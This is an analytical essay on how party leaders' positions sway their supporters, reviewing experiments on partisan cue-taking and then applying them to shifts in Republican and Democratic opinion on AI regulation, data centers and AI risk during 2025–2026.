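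If people use a leader's position as a shortcut, a good argument should still move them, because it gives them more evidence. If they are instead defending their side, an argument that their leader rejects should have little effect.

Agreement between a leader and his supporters does not prove that he influenced them, because he may have adopted their view. Researchers therefore need cases in which the leader's position changes for reasons unrelated to what supporters think. They can create such cases by random assignment or wait for a party to reverse its position.

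### Following a leader in either direction

Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used Trump's statements to separate loyalty to a party from belief in its ideas. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many of the same issues, so the researchers did not have to invent a position for him. They asked Americans about a series of policies. At random, some people read that Trump supported the liberal position, others read that he supported the conservative one, and a control group read nothing about him.

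In Barber and Pope's study, Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they had just read that Trump held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him. Principle does not easily explain why conservatives would move left because Trump did, and Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty was the stronger motive.

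The result for people who knew little seems to conflict with Zaller's model, but in an experiment well-informed people don't hear more of their party's messages than others do, as they normally would. Many of them also knew beforehand what Trump had said about these issues, a problem called pretreatment.

Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, looked for limits to this loyalty. A few weeks before the 2018 congressional elections, they asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. Just after the elections, they asked the same people for their positions on those issues, again randomly attaching a liberal Trump cue, a conservative one or none to each question. They scored the roughly 20,500 answers as 1 for the liberal position, 0 for "don't know" and −1 for the conservative position.

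The table shows how far each cue moved Republicans on this scale, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Positive numbers indicate movement in the liberal direction.

| Trump's stated position | Republicans who cared "not at all" about the issue | Republicans who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | +0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
| Conservative | −0.06 (−0.20 to 0.08) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.10) |

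A move of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 Republicans switching from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it. So a single sentence moved a noticeable minority of Republicans away from their party's usual position, even on issues they cared about very much. Republicans who cared very much about an issue followed the liberal cue about 30 percent less than those who did not care at all, and followed the conservative cue more. People with strong feelings about an issue seem to follow a leader readily when he goes further in the party's usual direction, and to resist somewhat when he departs from it.

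The size of that resistance is uncertain. The two intervals for the liberal cue overlap a good deal, and people said they cared "not at all" in only 3 percent of cases, so the figures in the first column rely heavily on the straight line the researchers fitted through all five levels of concern. Resistance varied with each person's own concern about the issue, but Barber and Pope found no effect when they substituted the issue's importance to the public as a whole. Few people feel strongly about a technology they have barely heard of, so a leader should meet less resistance from supporters while the technology is still new.

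Some Republicans in the experiments may have agreed with Trump to express support for him rather than a view about the policy, since agreeing in a survey had no consequences for them. Barber and Pope also acknowledge that they cannot separate loyalty to Trump from loyalty to the party he leads. Their earlier work found that Democrats followed cues from Obama too, but the evidence was weaker.

Studying a sudden reversal by a real party avoids some of these problems. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) followed Danish voters through two of them. In 2010 Denmark's center-right government dropped its opposition to cutting unemployment benefits and reduced the time people could claim them from four years to two. In his New Year's address on January 1, 2011, Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen proposed phasing out a popular early retirement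 scheme that his party had promised to leave alone.

Slothuus and Bisgaard interviewed the same people in five waves around these events. Voters' opinions changed immediately and substantially when their party changed its position, even when the new policy went against their earlier views. Because this was a panel, they could classify people by the party they had supported beforehand, so voters who left a party over its reversal did not distort the result.

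Supporters of other parties serve as the comparison group. Suppose support for the cuts rose by 15 points among the government's voters and by 3 points among everyone else. If both groups saw the same economic news, about 12 of the 15 points would be due to the reversal. This estimate includes the effects of everything that came with the reversal, such as ministers defending it and the press coverage they attracted, so the New Year's address may account for only part of the change in 2011.

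In related work on the economy, the same two researchers found that messages from party leaders can, "at least under some conditions", change how supporters interpret facts as well as which policies they favor. A head of government who plays down the danger of a technology might therefore make supporters less worried about it and less keen on regulation.

### When a leader surprises his own side

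Supporters who respond to a speech might be responding to the message or to the person delivering it. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, separated the two. Between October 16 and November 10, 2020, they recruited more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats online and played most of them a short recording before asking for their views on immigration.

The recordings came from two televised White House addresses. Obama's, in November 2014, protected some unauthorized immigrants from deportation and strengthened border security. Trump's, in January 2019, offered similar protections in return for border measures, to end a government shutdown. Each speech contained a passage favorable to immigrants and a passage hostile to illegal immigration. The researchers also had an actor record the same four passages, which they introduced as excerpts from a presidential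 speech without naming the president. Other participants heard Obama or Trump speak at the annual Thanksgiving turkey pardon, and a control group heard nothing.

Comparing the actor's version with the control group shows the effect of the words, and comparing the president's version with the actor's shows the effect of the person. Afrouzi and colleagues used the turkey speeches to test whether just hearing the leader's voice changes views on immigration, and found no sign that it does.

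Hearing a president's passage moved beliefs by between 2 and 8 percent in the direction of the message. The shift was statistically significant in seven of the eight combinations of passage and listeners' party. In nearly all cases, most of the shift came from the words alone, even though the passages contained emotional appeals and no evidence. The speaker's identity added to the effect only when a leader told his own party something it did not expect. Trump persuaded Republicans more than an actor reading the same words did when the message favored immigrants, and Obama persuaded Democrats more than the actor did when the message opposed illegal immigration. In these cases, the leader accounted for 44 to 60 percent of the total shift.

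The probability formula shows why surprise might matter. Suppose a Republican gives a 30 percent chance that protecting a group of immigrants is a good idea. She thinks Trump would support it 40 percent of the time if it were good and 5 percent of the time if it were bad. His support then multiplies her odds by eight, which raises her estimate to 77 percent. Now suppose he calls for a border wall, which she also gives a 30 percent chance of being a good idea. If she thinks he would do that 95 percent of the time if the wall were good and 90 percent of the time if it were bad, his call raises her estimate only to 31 percent. A Democrat who doesn't trust Trump's judgment would learn little from him in either case.

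Leaders were most persuasive when they moved toward the other side, so the speeches narrowed the gap between the parties' beliefs by about 30 percent. Half of that narrowing was due to the leaders themselves. The researchers point out that a trusted leader could just as easily widen the gap by surprising supporters with a move away from the other side.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants answered right after listening, and the study used only one president from each party. Listeners may also have guessed whose speech the actor was reading. If Republicans assumed that a passage defending immigrants came from Obama, the measured effect of the words includes their reaction to him.

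Just over half of voters called immigration very important to their vote in 2020, and Republicans in Barber and Pope's experiment resisted liberal cues more on issues that voters cared about. The two results are compatible, because the cues they resisted still had an effect, and a passage from a speech gives reasons that a one-sentence cue does not.

### Whether arguments still count

Even a trusted leader has to compete with other people's arguments. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports two survey experiments, one on drilling for oil and gas and one on immigration, that tested whether a wide gap between the parties changes how people weigh those arguments. Some participants read that the parties were far apart and internally united, and others read that the parties were closer and had members on both sides. Participants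 then read strong and weak arguments for and against the policy, along with each party's position.

People tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close, even if the other party had endorsed it. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party regardless of how good its argument was, and were more confident in the resulting opinions. A leader with a strong case for regulating a technology therefore has the best chance of winning over the other party's voters before that party's politicians have united against the idea.

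Later evidence is more encouraging about argument. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans, who gave about 22,500 answers. The messages contained arguments and evidence. The researchers varied whether people saw a message and whether they learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. They could then compare how well a message worked with and without the leader's opposition:

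support = a + b × message + c × leader opposes + d × (message × leader opposes)

Here b is the effect of the message alone, c is the effect of the leader's opposition alone, and d is the change in the message's effect when the leader opposes it. If party loyalty made people less receptive to arguments, d would be clearly negative. Tappin and colleagues found no evidence that d was meaningfully different from zero.

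The leader's position often had a larger effect (c) than the argument did (b). If an argument raises support by 5 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 8, support among people who get both ends up 3 points below where it started. Without the argument, it would have ended up 8 points below, so the argument still contributes 5 points even though support falls overall. These results favor the view that people treat a leader's position as one more piece of evidence.

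The two studies seem to disagree, but they tested different things. Druckman and colleagues gave people competing arguments, some strong and some weak. Tappin and colleagues mostly asked whether a single argument still moves people when their leader disagrees. People may be influenced by each argument they read and still fail to tell strong ones from weak ones when the parties are in conflict. The study by Tappin and colleagues is better evidence on whether loyal supporters stop listening altogether, because it covered 24 issues rather than two.

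Personal interest also limits a leader's influence. Slothuus and Bisgaard, in *Party over Pocketbook*, studied Danish voters who had a direct stake in a policy. Party positions moved these voters at least as much as they had moved people in earlier studies of less personal issues, but did not lead them to go against their own interests. A party may find it easier to win over people who would gain from a policy than people who would lose from it, which matters for any rule that would leave users or workers worse off.

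### Backlash to Trump's statements on censorship

Trump had long presented himself as a defender of free speech. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, he, his officials and other allies abruptly began to argue that some speech, including very negative news coverage, did not deserve constitutional protection. Polling, including by Morning Consult, suggested that Republicans had also become more supportive of speech restrictions. It could not show whether Republicans were following Trump or reacting to the killing.

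*Trump's anti-free speech rhetoric increases support for censorship among his voters* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by the political scientists Matthew Hall, Tyler Leigh and Brittany Solomon. They recruited 1,305 American adults, of whom 653 had voted for Trump in 2024 and 652 had not. One group read statements against free speech, adapted from real remarks by Trump, Attorney General Pam Bondi and Brendan Carr, the head of the federal communications regulator. Another group read the same statements reversed to defend free speech. A control group read nothing. Half of those who read statements saw them attributed to the real speakers, and half to an unnamed prominent politician.

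Everyone then said whether the government should be allowed to censor media outlets, websites, authors and speakers who attacked the participant's own party. Trump voters who had read the statements against free speech supported this more than Trump voters in the control group. Among other participants, reading the statements reduced support, which is a clear case of backlash. These participants also felt colder toward Trump, particularly when they saw his name on the quotes.

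The statements in favor of free speech had no significant effect on Trump voters. This fits Afrouzi and colleagues' results, since Trump had been making the same argument for years and his supporters expected it. More surprisingly, people who had not voted for Trump became more skeptical of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, after reading the statements. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it may be due to chance.

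Naming Trump and his officials made no detectable difference to support for censorship. Hall thinks most Republicans had already heard the rhetoric or recognized its style. But the test could have missed a sizable effect. Each of the three groups had about 218 Trump voters, and only half of those in each reading group saw the real names. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of 109 people is about 13 points. The margin for the comparison with the control group is about 9 points, so the shift the researchers did find there was probably not small.

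Hall and colleagues do not know how long the change lasts. They think it may fade if politicians stop calling for censorship and persist if they continue. The experiment also measured reactions to the statements without any reply, whereas in reality Democratic politicians replied quickly.

### What supporters would pay

The polling company Public First tried to measure this loyalty for Politico. On October 18–21, 2025, it showed 2,051 American adults pairs of imaginary bills. The descriptions gave each bill's effects on taxes, jobs or grocery prices and said whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed it, but did not say what the bill was for. Public First's pollster, Seb Wride, told Politico that once a politician has announced a policy, it can be impossible to separate support for the policy from support for the politician.

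The price of an endorsement is the change in taxes that would cancel it out:

price = effect of the endorsement on support ÷ effect of each extra dollar of tax

If, for example, an endorsement raised support for a bill by 26 points and each extra dollar of monthly tax lowered support by 0.4 points, the endorsement would offset a tax increase of $65 a month. Newsmax (2025) reported the actual results.

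| Voters | Who backs the bill | Monthly tax change at which the typical voter would still accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | Trump | $65 increase |
| Trump voters | Republican lawmakers, without Trump | $27 increase |
| Harris voters | Democrats | $61 increase |
| Harris voters | Trump | $33 cut |

Trump's endorsement was worth more than twice as much to his voters as an endorsement by other Republicans. Harris voters would reject a Trump-backed bill unless it saved them at least $33 a month. They would also give up more than 1,000 new jobs in their state and a 40-cent cut in the price of eggs to avoid one, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025). By this measure, Trump's endorsement put off his opponents about half as strongly as it attracted his supporters.

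The two sides would pay nearly the same for a bill that their own leaders backed, $65 and $61. Newsmax instead compared the $65 with $33 and presented the poll as evidence that Republicans are more committed. That comparison is less fair, because the $33 is what people would pay to oppose another side's leader. The poll's margin of error of 2.2 points applies to percentages for the full sample, so it is little guide to how precise the dollar figures are.

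Nobody paid anything, and $65 a month is $780 a year. People may find that much easier to promise to a pollster than to accept in their taxes. Slothuus and Bisgaard's Danish voters, who faced real consequences, did not follow their party against their own interests. The imaginary bills also had no purpose apart from their effects, so people had little to judge except the price and the names. In a real debate they would also hear arguments.

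Whether an endorsement helps overall depends on how many supporters and opponents hear it. A 2026 Politico poll found that Trump's endorsement might hurt Republican candidates more than it helps them in closely contested districts, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Endorsement Can Backfire in Swing Districts* (2026). Endorsements by many other prominent politicians and interest groups carried the same risk. The poll was about candidates rather than policies, but a head of government who endorses a safety law faces a similar trade-off, especially if the law needs votes from the other party.

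### An endorsement that changed behavior

Most of this evidence comes from survey answers, but one field experiment measured what people did about a new technology, the Covid-19 vaccines. By the autumn of 2021, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to be vaccinated, although Trump's administration had paid to speed up the vaccines' development and Trump had recommended them on Fox News. Biden was a poor messenger for Republicans who doubted the vaccines, because they did not trust him and he was known to support the vaccines. Trump was a far better one, because his supporters trusted him and many did not expect him to recommend vaccination.

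In October 2021 Bradley Larsen, Timothy Ryan, Steven Greene and colleagues turned Trump's interviews into a 27-second video and paid $100,000 to show it as an advertisement on YouTube. They described the results in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023). They randomly chose which American counties would receive the advertisement, then compared the number of vaccinations in those counties with the number in the others. People did not know they were in an experiment and could ignore the advertisement as they could any other.

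The advertisement led 103 more people to get vaccinated in the average county that received it. Across all 1,014 counties, that comes to about 104,000 vaccinations, at roughly 96 cents each. At the time, some American cities and states were offering people $100 to get a first dose.

The estimate is uncertain, with a reported one-tailed p-value of 0.097. If the advertisement had done nothing, chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about one time in ten. That p-value implies a standard error of about 79 vaccinations per county and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 50 fewer vaccinations to 260 more. By the usual standard in social science, the experiment did not prove that the advertisement worked. The spending was still probably worthwhile, because even 1,000 extra vaccinations would have cost only $100 each.

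Trump's supporters did not always follow him on vaccines. When he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. People at a rally care more than most about politics, which may have made them harder to persuade, just as people who cared strongly about an issue were in Barber and Pope's experiment. The advertisement reached a wider and less committed audience. It also asked for a single free action, which is easier than accepting a lasting cost or restriction.

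Trump was out of office when the advertisement ran, so his influence came from his party's trust in him rather than from the presidency. A sitting president has a larger audience but also attracts more opposition. The experiment measured total vaccinations in each county, so it cannot show whether seeing him put off some Democrats. Most Democrats had probably been vaccinated already.

### Australia's age limit for social media

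Party loyalty can also help a leader when the main parties agree, because supporters of each party hear the same position from someone they trust. When supporters move in opposite directions, the shifts nearly cancel. But if two parties each have the support of 35 percent of the public and both groups move 10 points toward a policy, overall support rises by 7 points.

In Australia, both main parties supported banning children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. The opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a ban in June 2024. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in September that his Labor government would legislate for an age limit, and in November he set it at 16. Parliament passed the bill that month, by 102 votes to 13 in the House of Representatives and 34 to 19 in the Senate. The law took effect on December 10, 2025.

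YouGov found that 61 percent of Australians supported a ban in August 2024, before the government's announcement, and 77 percent in November, as the bill went to Parliament. A 16-point rise between two polls of ordinary size is too large to be due to chance, so if the question was worded the same way in both, opinion had shifted.

The polls cannot show that Albanese caused the shift. News Corp, which owns many of the country's largest newspapers, had been campaigning for a higher age limit since May, and parents' groups and several state governments were also pressing for one. *The Anxious Generation*, a book by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt published in March, had prompted debate in many countries about how phones affect teenagers. The bill was also more specific by November, and people may find it easier to support a rule with a definite age than a general idea. Any of these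 could have raised support even if the prime minister had said nothing.

Agreement between the parties also rules out the kind of comparison that was possible in Denmark, because most Australian voters supported a party that backed the ban. The Greens opposed the bill, so a panel that followed Greens and Labor voters from August to November could have provided a partial test, though the two groups differ in age and internet use.

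The rise seems too large for party cues alone to explain. If supporters of the two main parties made up 70 percent of the public and nobody else changed their mind, those supporters would have had to move by 23 points on average. That is about twice the shift that Trump's liberal cues produced among Republicans who cared very much about an issue, and many of the Australians already agreed with the ban, so they could not have added to the rise.

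Albanese had also chosen a policy that most people already supported. Canes-Wrone found that American presidents usually do the same when they appeal to the public. Similar opinions were common in countries whose governments had not campaigned for a ban. Ipsos found in 2024 that about two-thirds of people across 30 countries thought children under 14 should not be allowed on social media.

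## American presidents and public attitudes to AI

Americans have not heard a consistent message about AI, whereas Australian voters heard the same message about social media from both main parties. President Trump has changed his emphasis several times, and the Democrats have not agreed on a position. But most of Trump's changes can be dated, and pollsters asked about AI before and after several of them.

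### What presidents have told the public

Joe Biden told Americans that AI held great promise and serious risks. In October 2023 he ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws, arguing that companies needed a single national set of rules. In his State of the Union address two months later, he talked about AI mainly in relation to electricity bills.

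In May 2026 Trump showed interest in safety tests for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), then retreated from the idea. In June he signed an order for security agencies to develop benchmarks for advanced models' hacking abilities, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*.

In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked the AI industry to show restraint and "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed. By September 14 Trump had replied on his platform, Truth Social. According to Roytburg, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown.

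He also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Yet on September 29 he met company leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Their voluntary principles included independent audits but no penalties for violations, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

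Democratic voters had even less guidance. Their party talked about the urgency of AI but had no shared plan, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). In July 2026, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters had preferred the Democrats to handle AI by 51 to 46 percent in April, according to Fox News (2026), but a New York Times/Siena poll in September had the Republicans ahead by 42 to 40 percent. Both leads were within the margin of error, so neither party had a clear advantage on the issue.

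### Republican and Democratic opinion since 2021

The table gives results by party for questions that a pollster asked at least twice in the same form. The figures on concern come from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and those on confidence come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The last three rows come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania.

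| View | Dates | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 → June 2025 | 59 → 50 | 46 → 51 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 → Feb 2026 | 70 → 61 | 54 → 74 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 → Feb 2026 | 60 → 53 | 59 → 65 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–Mar → June–July 2026 | 53 → 58 | 77 → 80 |
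| AI's impact on the United States will be negative | Feb–Mar → June–July 2026 | 38 → 36 | 45 → 41 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Feb–Mar → June–July 2026 | 39 → 54 | 57 → 69 |

Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about AI since 2021, but the gap had closed by June 2025, partly because Republican concern fell by 9 points in two years. The 2025 survey of 5,023 people probably included about 2,400 Republicans and Republican leaners, so a fall of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is consistent with Republicans following Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order and promoted the technology.

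However, the 2025 survey took place only five months into Trump's term, before most of his statements about AI risk, and Republican concern may have begun to fall while Biden was still president. Republicans may also have felt better about the country in general once their party held the White House.

The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, then to 51 percent in 2025. Three-quarters of that rise came while a Democrat was president, so it can't be explained simply by whether Democrats liked the president. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which introduced millions of people to AI, is a likelier cause than anything either president said.

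Trust in the government changed much more. In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, but by February 2026 they were 13 points less likely. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, the national share lacking confidence rose only from 62 to 67 percent. In an early 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent lacked faith in the federal government on AI, a share that had hardly changed since 2023.

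The swap between the parties probably reflects views of Trump more than views of AI. People judging "the U.S. government" are partly judging whoever runs it, and the government changed hands between the two surveys. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. A third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Few people in either party can have compared the two sets of rules, so they seem to have answered according to which government they liked.

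Republican trust also had limits. In February 2026, 61 percent of Republicans still had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, even though most of them supported the president who led it. In mid-2026, CBS News found that Republicans were generally divided over whether government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI.

### The order against state laws

Trump's order of December 2025 gave voters a clear position to copy, that national AI rules should override state ones. In a Fox News poll that month, 28 percent of voters said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments and 24 percent chose Congress. Only 11 percent chose the president.

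Two to three months after the order, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Republicans favored the federal government by 47 percent to 15, and Democrats by 57 percent to 15. A third of the public was unsure. If Republicans had taken up Trump's argument, they should have preferred federal leadership at least as strongly as Democrats did. But Annenberg had no figures from before the order, so Republican support for federal leadership may have been even lower in November. The question also did not separate people's reasons for preferring federal leadership. Trump wanted one national rulebook to keep regulation light, while a Democrat could choose the federal government in the hope of strict national rules.

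### The retreat from safety testing

Annenberg surveyed the public before and after May 2026, when Trump took up safety testing and then dropped it. The surveys are a good test of whether he changed attitudes, because 1,241 people answered both and their answers can be compared.

Opinion on regulation barely moved. The share of the public who thought the government had done too little rose by 2.5 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.1 to 7.2). Among people who answered both surveys, it rose by 3.4 points (−0.3 to 7.1). Among Republicans it rose by 5 points, but with about 510 Republicans in each survey, the margin of error for that change is about 8 points after weighting. The overall rise is in the direction the thermostat model predicts but is too small to confirm the model.

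Few people may have heard about Trump's change of mind. In the spring, 77 percent of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 72 percent in the summer. That question covers all news about AI, so it doesn't measure how many people heard about safety testing, but nothing suggests that the subject suddenly became prominent in May.

Opposition to data centers, by contrast, rose by 12 points across the public and by 15 points among Republicans. Trump had spoken about data centers more than about any other part of AI policy. On February 24, a week after Annenberg began its spring survey, he had promised that technology companies would protect households from higher electricity bills. By the summer, 54 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their area and 19 percent would support one, down from 28 percent in the spring. The polling company YouGov found a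 similar level of opposition among Republicans in late May, at 52 percent (*Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, 2026).

Republicans might have turned against data centers even faster without Trump's promise, and surveys can't test that. Even so, this is the largest well-measured shift in opinion on any AI question in 2026, and Republicans moved away from their president's position. He was asking them to accept data centers near their homes, and the likely effect on their bills would have persuaded many voters more than his word.

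Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell while Trump was promoting AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to do so fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026. This was the largest fall in any political group, although Republicans remained the most trusting. Pew, however, found that Republican confidence in AI companies rose between 2024 and early 2026. Republicans may have warmed to the industry when Trump returned to office and then cooled, which would fit both results, but the polls asked different questions, so this order of events is a guess.

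### After the September posts

Trump's mid-September posts were his clearest statement on AI risk, but their effect is the hardest to assess. A good test would need the same question, with results by party, asked shortly before and after September 14. The polls closest to that date used different wording for similar questions.

In late May, 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll conducted between September 24 and 28, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said it was developing too fast, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). If the two polls are comparable, the gap between the parties grew from 5 to 22 points, mostly because Republicans became less worried.

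The two polls are too different to support that conclusion. YouGov interviews people who have signed up to take surveys, while AP-NORC recruits its panel at random. One percent of YouGov's respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8 percent of AP-NORC's, which suggests that the two polls would have given different answers even on the same day. YouGov's own results also vary. *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026) reports a YouGov poll taken three weeks before the late-May one, in which 71 percent of all Americans said AI was moving too fast in answer to a similar question. The late-May figure was 65 percent.

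A pattern across several polls is a little more convincing than any one pair. In the summer, Democrats and Republicans differed by about 5 points on whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether its impact on the country would be negative. In the autumn polls, the gaps ranged from 16 to 24 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious from September 18 to 21, days after Trump's posts. In October, ABC News reported that 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said AI was bad for society, while 40 and 24 percent saw a high risk of human extinction.

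The parties may therefore have moved apart on the dangers of AI in September, much as they did on global warming during Clinton's 1997 campaign. But questions about "very serious" risks and extinction might have divided the parties just as much in June, if anyone had asked them.

Support for regulation shows no such pattern. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 53 percent in the spring and 58 percent in the summer. 商傳媒 reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 61 percent of Republican voters and about 80 percent of Democratic voters wanted stricter regulation. The gap between the parties was 24 points in the spring, 22 in the summer and about 19 in October. Reuters/Ipsos used a different question and interviewed registered voters, so the apparent rise among Republicans is weak evidence of a real one. But if Trump's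 posts had turned many Republicans against regulation, a majority of 61 percent three weeks later would be surprising.

A third of Republicans in the same poll said Trump's administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Republican voters were also hearing a different message from some figures on their own side, such as his former adviser Steve Bannon, who wanted the federal government to act.

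### Republicans who did not know where Trump stood

Voters can follow a leader only if they know his position. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives one page of results from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, immediately after the posts. Every Republican surveyed either approved or disapproved of Trump's performance as president. But 42 percent of Republicans were not sure about his handling of AI policy, while 40 percent approved and 18 percent disapproved.

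The survey also asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first. He had just dismissed the case for guardrails, yet only 42 percent of Republicans answered innovation. Twenty-eight percent answered safety and 30 percent were not sure. Some Republicans may have believed that winning the race with China was the safest course, so "safety" was not always a wrong answer. Still, fewer than half of Republicans seem to have received the message he intended.

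These figures give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. In Barber and Pope's experiments, a statement of Trump's position moved about one Republican in ten, even on issues they cared about. If 42 percent of Republicans had heard his position on AI and one in ten of them accepted it, then

0.42 × 0.10 = 0.042

or about 4 points among Republicans. A typical YouGov poll of 1,600 adults includes about 530 Republicans. The margin of error for a change between two such groups is about 6 points, or about 7 with an ordinary allowance for weighting. Even if YouGov had asked exactly the right question on both sides of September 14, it would probably have missed an effect of this size.

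Trump also had less influence than a year earlier. His approval among Republicans had fallen by 11 points in a month, according to Morris (2026), a data journalist who runs a monthly poll with the firm Verasight. Among all Americans, 33 percent approved of him and 63 percent disapproved, his worst rating in the poll's 16 rounds. If popular presidents persuade people more easily, as Page and colleagues believed, Trump was in a weak position to change attitudes in September 2026.

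Most Republicans who disagreed with Trump on AI did not hold it against him. In *Trump and AI*, 73 percent of Republicans ranked safety above innovation, but only 18 percent disapproved of his handling of the issue. George W. Bush had met with similar tolerance over stem cells. In Trump's case, the reason may be that voters were thinking about other issues. In YouGov's late-May poll, 32 percent of Americans named inflation as the most important issue, followed by jobs, health care, civil rights, taxes and immigration. AI was not among the leading answers.

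### Whether Democrats moved away from Trump

Democrats' loss of confidence in the government, by 20 points in about two years, is the clearest sign of a backlash against Trump.

Opinions of AI companies changed in a similar way. The Harris polling company rates the reputations of 100 well-known American brands each year for Axios. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 it was 12 points higher. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and other companies connected with AI. In Pew's polling, the gap between the parties in lack of confidence in AI companies also grew, from 1 point to 12.

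Anthropic is an exception. Earlier in 2026 it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Its reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Democrats seem to have been judging companies partly by how close their leaders were to Trump, since a reaction against AI itself should have lowered their ratings of Anthropic too. Endres and colleagues found a similar effect when Trump criticized companies on Twitter.

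The best evidence on fear of AI, as distinct from a poor opinion of OpenAI, comes from a question that YouGov asked in both 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals who worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives it hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent, even though Trump had rejected such warnings. Almost all of the growing difference between the two groups therefore came from liberals.

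Much else happened in those three years besides Trump's statements. AI became much more capable, and liberals may have followed researchers' warnings more closely than conservatives did. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Democrats who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly, from 45 percent in spring 2026 to 41 percent that summer, while Trump was moving away from safety testing. That change is within the margin of error, but it does not support the idea that Democrats were steadily reacting against him.

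Age accounts for only a small part of the difference. Young people lean Democratic, and Gallup found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. If a quarter of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans were under 30, and only under-30s changed their minds, a 20-point rise among them would raise the Democratic total by 5 points and the Republican total by 3, widening the gap by 2 points. The gap between liberals and conservatives on YouGov's question grew by 20 points.

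### Jobs, data centers and warnings from the industry

Several other influences were at work in 2026, and most of them reached both parties.

The most widespread fear was for jobs. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten expected the same, and views of AI became more negative even as more people used it. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for competition from foreign workers, 73 percent for large companies and 60 percent for illegal immigration, which had been at the center of Trump's politics for a decade.

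Democrats worried more than Republicans about AI's effect on jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm employment. In the spring, 35 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. Because job fears are common and differ by party, they could produce some of the divergence between the parties even without Trump's influence.

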